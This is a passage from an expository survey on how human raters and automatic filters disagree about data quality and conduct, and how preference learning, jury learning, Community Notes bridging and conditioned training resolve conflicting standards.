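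General carelessness would have lowered agreement on all five questions. The raters shared a dialect and a background in linguistics, but this did not give them the same standard. Three raters are too few to show whether they disagreed about values or about what the last two questions meant.

### Which web pages count as good

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the filter that OpenAI used for its 2020 model GPT-3. The filter scores how closely a page resembles Wikipedia, books and widely shared web articles. They applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. Articles from larger schools scored higher, as did those from urban areas with expensive homes and many college graduates.

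Each effect was modest. With the other factors held fixed, doubling local home values raised a school's average score by 1 percentage point, and so did adding 17 points to the share of adults with degrees. Combined, the effects were larger. In the model, a school in a fully urban county would score about 14 points above one in a fully rural county if it also had eight times as many students, local homes eight times as expensive and a share of adults with degrees 40 points higher. Together, the factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

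Subject matter had larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above one about food. The filter's scores also agreed poorly with other judgments of quality. News from unreliable outlets scored about as well as news from reliable ones. For essays from an English exam, the essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiners' grade did.

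Newer classifiers also disagree with each other. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared DCLM's classifier, which favors pages that resemble helpful explanations, with FineWeb-Edu's, which rates educational value. Between them, the two classifiers rated 11.4 million documents from one web crawl as high quality, but both gave that rating to only 10.1 percent of these. DCLM's classifier accepted 22 percent of the documents that FineWeb-Edu's accepted. In a related test it accepted 11 percent of all text, so the overlap was about twice what chance would produce.

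Models trained on the two selections nevertheless did about equally well, averaging 59.0 on ten tests with FineWeb-Edu's classifier and 58.4 with DCLM's. *SmolLM2* (2025) found that FineWeb-Edu's pages gave better results on academic questions and DCLM's on common sense. This fits with *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), which found that the educational classifier favors pages about teaching and history over those about business, film and travel. The pattern does not always hold, since DCLM's classifier was slightly ahead on general knowledge in the *Nemotron-CC* tests. The classifiers apply different standards, and the choice of tests affects which one looks better.

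### The same classifiers in other languages

Developers often train a quality classifier on English and then apply it to other languages. Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, found that such classifiers can differ on whether English or non-English websites score higher. DCLM's classifier gave non-English sites a median score of 0.29 and English sites 0.0005, while one of Nemotron-CC's gave non-English sites 0.37 and English sites 0.49. A developer who uses a single cutoff for all languages could therefore favor either group, depending on the classifier.

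In *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (2025), Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues used English examples to train filters for French text. A filter trained on DCLM's examples improved a French model's test scores, but one trained on FineWeb-Edu's ratings did no better than no filter. They counted pages rated 2 out of 5 as good, and this low cutoff may explain part of the difference.

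Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, take a more optimistic view, treating quality as a measurable density of information rather than a matter of taste. Their classifier for Nordic languages, which had seen no French, ranked French pages much as a French classifier did, with a rank correlation of 0.88. A model trained on the pages it selected scored slightly higher on average than one trained on the French classifier's selection. But both classifiers learned from the same kinds of trusted examples, such as exam questions and instructions for chatbots, and Turki and colleagues acknowledge that the classifiers may have learned to recognize the format. The result is good evidence that one standard can carry over between languages, but it does not show that people would agree on that standard.

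### Dialects and topics that filters remove

Deas and colleagues tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality. Thirteen were more likely to drop text in African American Language than text in the English associated with white Americans. An older method, a list of forbidden words, was used to filter C4, a widely used web collection. By the researchers' counts, the list removed 37 percent of the documents that a dialect detector had labeled as African American Language, compared with 8 percent of all documents.

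These figures are uncertain because the detector may have mislabeled many of the texts. The test of 16 filters used texts that the detector had scored at 0.8 or higher, but in C4, raters found the dialect in fewer than a third of texts with such scores. Many of the mislabeled documents were lists of search terms and musicians' names, which a good filter should remove. The word list also removed many texts that the raters considered inappropriate or stereotyped.

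Filters can also remove text because of its topic. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, audited four filters for training data and three "guardrails", models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, they compared those that mention transgender people with those that mention cisgender people. A list of sexual vocabulary flagged 76.8 percent of the sentences about transgender people and 48.5 percent of those about cisgender people. All three guardrails showed a similar gap, while a list of slurs showed a small gap in the opposite direction. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) compared seven filters and found that they consistently disadvantaged women and differed greatly in the harmful material they removed.

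Two linguistics students would have kept 88.5 percent of the filter-flagged sentences that Stranisci and colleagues showed them. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, so this figure does not estimate the filters' usual error rate. The students made the same decision 85 percent of the time. Because both kept most sentences, they would have agreed about 72 percent of the time by chance, so their kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46. Much of their disagreement with the vocabulary list probably arises because the list ignores context and flags a word whether it appears in pornography or in health advice.

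### How raters of conduct divide

People often disagree about conduct too. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement scores of 0.44 for politeness, 0.27 for toxicity and 0.24 for safety in several large collections of ratings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) also reports 0.24, for 31,980 ratings in which people from 30 demographic groups judged harm in AI-generated images.

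How much people disagree can depend as much on the topic as on the groups they belong to. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) measured how well supporters of different US parties agreed on which comments were offensive.

| Groups compared | General comments | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
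| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

On abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed with each other about as well as they did on general comments, but neither group agreed with Democrats. Different values would produce this pattern. On guns, no group agreed with any other. A clash between two camps is a less convincing explanation for this, and random answers would give the same result.

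*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) is the largest recent study of who prefers which model. Its authors work for Prolific, which supplied the raters. In the study, 23,404 people in the US and UK talked to two models at once and chose the better one. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank among 28 models differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average across age groups, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came second among the youngest British users and tenth among those aged 55 or over. However, many lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so small differences in taste could move them several places. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on all five of the study's criteria.

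Nationality may predict which answers people prefer less well than one would expect. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, written to reflect values such as tradition or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. Some of this spread may be noise, since each person made only about seven choices on each of the two main dimensions, if the requests were evenly divided between them. Existing data can also hide disagreement, because raters cannot show a preference for an answer they are not offered. When 21 language models each produced four answers to a request, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no answer that favored tradition, or none that favored security.

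Other studies found no clear divisions between groups. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the preferable action in everyday situations, and every demographic group favored a given trait to about the same degree. *HumT DumT* (2025) found no significant differences by race, gender or age in how much PRISM's raters liked a human-like tone. In *PluriHarms*, the raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in harm ratings, or 6.9 percent when the model included combinations of traits.

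People in the same group can hold different values, so weak group differences do not prove that disagreement is noise. Li, Mire and colleagues found that safety models predicted harm ratings better when adapted to the individual rater, which would not happen if raters answered at random. However, some of the improvement may come from learning how strict each rater is, which can differ even when raters agree on which requests are worse.

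### Contested tactics in games

The dispute over Fnatic's hidden ledge in Counter-Strike involved both missing context and different values. Both teams knew what had happened, so carelessness was not the problem. A viewer who saw only the comeback would lack context, such as Fnatic's claim about its opponents' own trick. But two people who knew everything could still disagree about whether the tactic was fair, and removing the ledge did not settle that question.

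Players resent some tactics that don't exploit any flaw in the game, such as the Pokémon agents' habit of healing in hopeless positions. Healing is an ordinary move, and some players may regard fighting to the end as good play, while others see it as a waste of their time. A log of moves and results would look the same whichever view the players held.

Researchers could separate the causes of such disputes by surveying players. They could show each player the same clip twice, several weeks apart, and tell a random half what the opponents had done. If players gave the same answer both times and the extra information made little difference, the remaining disagreement would probably be about what counts as fair.

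### Does disagreement average out?

A common reply is that disagreement is mostly noise and disappears with enough ratings. This is partly true. Suppose that rater $j$ gives record $i$ the score

$$y_{ij} = q_i + b_i + v_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $q_i$ is the record's quality by the intended standard, $b_i$ is an error that all raters share, $v_{ij}$ is the effect of the rater's own standard and $e_{ij}$ is random error. Averaging over many raters removes only $e_{ij}$. The shared error stays, and the average of $v_{ij}$ depends on who the raters are. The reply therefore holds if raters make independent errors that lean in no particular direction, if they have the same standard or differ in ways that cancel out, and if each record gets enough ratings.

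Enough ratings can make even a poor measure stable. If a single rating has a reliability of $\rho$, the average of $m$ ratings has a reliability of

$$\frac{m\rho}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.24$, about the level of agreement on safety, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.49 and the average of thirty has a reliability of 0.90. *Ruddit* (2021), a collection of offensiveness scores for Reddit comments, uses a related check. It randomly splits the ratings in half, computes scores from each half and measures the correlation between the two sets. A high correlation shows that a similar group of raters would produce similar scores, but it doesn't show that the raters share a standard. If 60 percent of raters score a joke 90 for offensiveness and the rest score it 10, large random samples will reliably average about 58, even though no rater gave it that score.

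The evidence also suggests that random errors do not always cancel out. When Ghafouri and colleagues divided the *PluriHarms* raters by how often they contradicted themselves, the less consistent half gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on 18.6 percent of requests. Part of this pattern may come from the limits of the scale, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict themselves. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that offensive-language examples with low agreement still helped train classifiers, which would be unlikely if their labels were random.

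More ratings can hide a real division, as with the map bug in the example team game. Suppose 60 percent of players consider using the bug cheating, 40 percent think it's fair, and everyone reports their own view correctly 90 percent of the time. A randomly chosen player then calls it cheating with probability $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.58$. A majority of 101 players calls it cheating about 95 percent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 practically always does.

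Asking each player the question twice would show that the players hold different views. Two random players give the same answer 51 percent of the time, but one player asked twice gives the same answer 82 percent of the time. Both figures would be 51 percent if the disagreement were pure noise, with every player calling the bug cheating 58 percent of the time. The large panel's near-certainty depends on who is on it. If 60 percent of players considered the bug fair instead, the panel would be just as certain that it was fair.

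## Learning when standards conflict

A method that learns one score from judges with different standards has to resolve their disagreements, often without anyone choosing how. Suppose 60 percent of the judges in the example team game enjoy clever tricks and rank the three actions, from best to worst, as bug, help, alone. The other 40 percent consider the bug cheating and rank them help, alone, bug.

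The bug wins a majority vote against either alternative, because 60 percent of the judges prefer it to helping and 60 percent prefer it to pushing on alone. The Borda count, an 18th-century voting rule, produces a different winner. Each judge gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

| Action | Points from the 60 percent | Points from the 40 percent | Average |
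|---|---|---|---|
| Help the teammate | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Exploit the map bug | 2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Push on alone | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |

Majority rule gives the larger group its favorite, while the Borda count favors an action that both groups can accept. Helping wins under the Borda count because nobody ranks it last.

### How preference learning settles the dispute

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the training data, such as who the judge was. They prove that a reward model trained on such data with the Bradley-Terry loss ranks options by their Borda count. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof:

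1. Let $P(a \succ b)$ be the share of judges who prefer $a$ to $b$, with $P(a \succ a) = \frac{1}{2}$, and suppose that every pair appears equally often.
2. When the loss is at its minimum, a tiny change in any reward $r(a)$ leaves it unchanged. This requires
$$\sum_b \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_b P(a \succ b)$$
The right side is the Borda count of $a$ plus one half.
3. The function $f(t) = \sum_b \sigma(t - r(b))$ rises with $t$, and the left side is $f(r(a))$. An option with a higher Borda count must therefore have a higher reward.

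In the example, the learned reward for helping is about 0.3 higher than for the bug and 1.5 higher than for pushing on. The model then predicts that 58 percent of judges prefer helping to the bug, but only 40 percent do. No set of rewards with one value per option could fit this panel exactly.

The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each option any reward. The winner also depends on which options the judges compare. If common options appear in more comparisons, helping beats the bug only when pushing on alone makes up more than a fifth of the options. If somebody adds three more versions of the bug, such as other routes to the same ledge, and the judges are indifferent between them, each version scores 2.7 and helping scores 2.6, although no judge has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models readily produce many wordings of the same answer,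 so this can easily happen in chat data.

Developers often collect several judgments of each pair and keep only the majority's verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this leads to the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many majority votes they win, so the bug would come first. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that preference learning also follows the majority if a single evaluator labels each pair, though the recorded majority is then that one person's opinion. In *Differential Voting* (2026), An, Nakshbandi and Du designed training losses that approximate different voting rules, so that a developer can choose the rule deliberately. The choice is still difficult because each rule lacks some property people want from a fair vote.

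Judges can also manipulate a Borda count by lying about their rankings. If a little over a third of the bug's supporters falsely ranked helping last, helping's score would drop below 1.2 and the bug would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much each judge cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor students. Preference learning teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though poor students lose far more from this than the others gain. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone.

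### Predicting a spread of values

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose is to predict a distribution of values for each option. In the simpler version, a network predicts an average $m$ and a spread $s$ for each option. If a judge prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m_a - m_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a value. A large spread indicates that something missing from the data affects how people judge the option.

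In the team game, using the bug has the highest average and by far the largest spread under the best fit. A learner that maximizes the average would therefore use the bug, while a cautious learner that maximizes a low percentile would help the teammate.

They tested this on a set of chatbot comparisons in which raters had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. The model was not told which standard applied to each pair. The answers themselves explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The next test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help.

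| Reward model | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, using the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, using the 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Full distribution, using the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Full distribution, using the 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a distribution made the reward models slightly worse at resisting jailbreaks until the team also made them cautious. The test covered only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. Caution also has a drawback, since a small group can block anything it strongly dislikes. The spread of a predicted distribution shows that people disagree, but not who disagrees.

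### Modeling each rater

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Lam and colleagues, 2022) keeps track of who disagrees by training a network to predict how each rater in a dataset would score a new comment for toxicity. The network uses the comment's text and the rater's identity and demographic groups. A developer then chooses the makeup of a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men. The program draws 100 juries with that makeup, averages the predicted scores within each one and reports the median of those averages.

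On a scale from 0 to 4, the predictions for individual raters were off by 0.61 on average. A standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everyone was off by 0.90, and a version that used only the raters' groups was off by 0.81. When 16 content moderators designed their own juries, 13.6 percent of the verdicts differed from the standard classifier's. The original raters had also disagreed more about the comments whose verdicts changed.

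Someone still has to choose who sits on the jury. A jury with seven supporters of the map bug would approve of it, and one with five would not. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier, and they recommend that organizations publish the makeup of their juries. They also warn that the method may need private facts about raters, such as their sexual orientation, which could leak.

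Later tests on language models support modeling individuals rather than groups. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained Llama 3 8B on 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, covering qualities such as politeness and safety. Adding a rater's age, gender, race and education improved predictions a little, and adding an identity number improved them much more. Neither helped with people outside the training data. The demographic details had helped mainly because unusual combinations of them identified individual raters. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) partly disagrees, finding that richer combinations of traits explain a substantial part of the variation. Unless that result holds for new raters, a jury can represent only people who have already rated many examples.

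### Favoring what opposed groups both approve

Bridging looks for behavior that groups who usually disagree both approve of. Its largest use is Community Notes, a system on the social network X in which volunteers write and rate notes that add context to misleading posts. The system predicts the rating that person $u$ gives note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall average, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale learned from past ratings. In practice, this scale closely matches the political left-right spectrum. The product $f_u f_n$ accounts for approval that comes from a shared viewpoint, so $i_n$ measures the approval that remains. X shows a note publicly if $i_n$ is high enough.

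If each judge in the team game approves of their top two actions, everyone approves of helping, while only one group approves of the bug and only the other approves of pushing on. Bridging would pick helping even if the bug's supporters made up 90 percent of the judges, whereas the Borda count would then pick the bug, with 1.8 points to helping's 1.1.

Language models can write notes with this kind of broad appeal. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran an AI note writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human ones, using 108,169 ratings. On average, people on the left, in the center and on the right all rated the AI notes higher. The advantage was about 10 percentage points in the center and shrank toward both extremes, faster on the right. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes also had higher bridging scores (0.21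 compared with 0.18), but they did not qualify for public display significantly more often.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes a writer that, unlike that one, was trained on the ratings. The Community Notes team further trained a version of the language model Grok on what raters had found helpful, and used it alongside an ordinary version. Other models discarded drafts that seemed unlikely to succeed, and one more deleted published notes that started badly. In June 2026, this system wrote 41 percent of proposed notes and 52 percent of those that X showed publicly, while using only 22 percent of the raters' effort. The study does not separate the effect of the training from that of the filters.

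A system that rewards broad approval can encourage blandness. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) warns that a model trained only to maximize the bridging score would quickly settle on safe, dull notes. Bridging also depends on finding the right divide, because a note that pleases left and right could still offend one side of another divide. X uses a single scale, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) refits the model with two dimensions to test whether one is enough. Bridging also could not select an action in the team game if each group approved only of its own favorite.

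### Choosing a standard when the model is used

Another option is to train one model on many standards and choose between them later. *Controllable Safety Alignment* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2024) does this with written safety rules, such as those of a game studio that allows bloody fights but not severed limbs. Its method, CoSAlign, builds preference pairs, each with a written standard, and uses a language model to judge which answer is better under that standard. The model being trained then learns from the pairs with the standard in its prompt.

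They score each answer by multiplying its helpfulness by +1 if it follows the standard and −1 if it breaks it. Putting the standard in the prompt lowered the score of GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, from 0.281 to 0.251, and adding five examples lowered it to 0.222. CoSAlign substantially improved the models they trained, including on standards absent from the training data. Newer models may follow written rules better without special training.

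It matters whose standard the model learns. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) tests, among other things, whether a model can give the most common survey answer in a demographic group. A model that passes has learned the group's most common opinion, which may not help members who disagree.

Letting each user choose also works better for private conversations than for shared activities. If one player picks a teammate that uses the map bug, everyone else in the match has to play with that choice. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) distinguishes adapting to a chosen view from representing a range of views and from matching how often people in a population hold each view. A chatbot can describe both opinions of the bug, but an AI teammate has to either use it or not. If the teammate matched the judges' first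 choices, it would use the bug 60 percent of the time, which neither group wants.

### Does conditioning scale better than filtering?

These results suggest an argument for conditioning, which should scale better than filtering when people disagree. A filter fixes the standard before training, so if a second group objects, the developer has to filter the log again and train another model. A conditioned model trains once on the whole log, with each group's verdict as an input, and the standard can be chosen after training. With twenty groups, conditioning would need one training run instead of twenty.

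This overstates the saving, because a developer can train one model on the whole log and then briefly fine-tune a copy for each group, much as Mathieu and colleagues did with the games of the best StarCraft players. The argument also faces three more serious objections.

**The tags already reflect a standard**, because somebody chose the judge who produced them. If a model's only tags are "win" and "loss", its user cannot ask for a fair match. Conditioning therefore postpones the choice only among standards that somebody has already applied to the log.

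One reply is to tag facts instead of verdicts. People who consider the map bug cheating and people who think it fair can both use a tag that records whether a player used the bug. Developers already tag facts in large training runs. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a language model trained on documents tagged with their content type, language, domain and source. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that a model trained with detailed tags on 60 billion tokens matched one trained without tags on 100 billion, while coarse tags made no noticeable difference. Factual tags weaken the objection but do not answer it completely, because somebody still decides which facts to record, and some standards depend on things a log may not show, such as whether a player meant to mock an opponent.

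**Given the wrong tag, a model can still behave in ways that a group objects to.** For models that a company runs itself, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues propose that only authorized customers submit a standard, that the provider review and edit it, and that ordinary users never get access to the model that accepts any standard. *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) suggests a compromise in which risky text stays in the training data but the model does not learn to produce it.

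This objection matters more for some behaviors than others. The 4chan experiments by Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained on abusive text can be easier to steer away from abuse. By contrast, nearly every standard prohibits instructions for building a weapon, so there is little disagreement to preserve, and the difficulty of reversing filtering is an advantage.

Each added standard leaves fewer episodes, on average, for each combination of passes and failures. Ten yes-or-no standards divide a log into $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ such combinations, or cells. A million episodes split evenly would put about 977 in each cell, and with twenty standards there would be more cells than episodes. Real logs split unevenly, so some cells are much smaller than the average. For example, if one episode in ten fails each standard, independently of the others, about 349,000 of the million pass all ten, but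 only about six pass a particular five and fail the other five.

This is a bigger problem for filtering than for conditioning. A filter that keeps only one exact combination of tags leaves 977 episodes to learn everything from, while a conditioned model can learn to move and aim from the full million. The model also doesn't have to learn each combination separately. If a standard affects behavior in the same way whatever the other tags are, the model has half a million examples for each value of that standard's tag. Users can also leave out the tags they don't care about, if training sometimes left them out too. A request that specifies three standards then matches 125,000 episodes.

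Whether models combine tags this well is less certain. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) tested image generators on new combinations of familiar attributes. A diffusion model that received the exact attributes scored 97.3 on combinations from its training data and 98.4 on new ones. A model that builds images from discrete tokens fell from 85.6 to 39.5. When the diffusion model received incomplete verbal descriptions instead, it scored 47.3 on new combinations. Language models also predict discrete tokens, so the token-based model's result may be the better guide, although pictures are very different from conduct. In *Beyond URLs*, a language model that received both a web address and a detailed quality score did not use either consistently.

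Some cells are empty because the standards contradict each other. For example, a player cannot use the map bug and also satisfy a referee who bans it, so collecting more data will not fill that cell.

The argument therefore holds best when there are a few well-populated standards, the disputed behavior is not dangerous, and the provider controls the tags.

### Weighting, preference pairs and new judges

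Weighting also fixes the standard before training, since the weights come from a particular score. It loses less data than a strict filter. If each failed standard multiplies a record's weight by 0.37, and half the episodes fail each of ten standards, a million episodes are as informative as about 147,000 equally weighted ones. But weighting still produces one policy with a fixed compromise between the standards. A developer can put off the choice by training a separate value function for each standard and using one of them to select among the model's candidate actions. Each new standard then needs a new value function, but the model can stay the same.

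Preference relabeling fixes the standard at the time someone marks one record in each pair as better. If marks from several groups are pooled, the Borda result applies, and training resolves the groups' disagreements implicitly. CoSAlign avoids this by adding the standard to each pair. Any method that takes the standard as an input therefore has the advantage claimed for conditioning, even if it learns from comparisons. The other objections to conditioning also apply, since the model can still learn rejected behavior if it first trained on the whole log, and it needs enough pairs for each combination of standards.

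All four uses need fresh judgments when existing tags don't cover a new standard. At one minute per episode, judging a million episodes would take about 16,700 hours, so developers usually collect judgments on a small sample and train a model to score the rest. Jelley and colleagues needed only about 100 comparisons for a simple rule about where to run. Personal standards can take many more. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) used hundreds of judgments from each rater, and reports that raters with only a few judgments remain a problem. *PEBS* (2026) reduces the number needed by starting from a shared reward model and learning a small correction for each rater. When there is little data, the correction stays close to the average.

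Written standards may take even less work to update. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a judge model that reads a policy together with the content it has to classify. Changing the policy means editing text, whereas a traditional classifier has to be retrained. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that this kind of judging takes a lot of computation. A similar internal tool used as much as 16 percent of all computation in some of OpenAI's product launches.

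Many people cannot write down their standard in advance. In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) had a language model interview people about examples of an agent's behavior. Another model then used each person's interview to judge new examples on their behalf. In studies with 30 participants, these judges were 9 to 12 percent more accurate than similar ones without the reflective interview.
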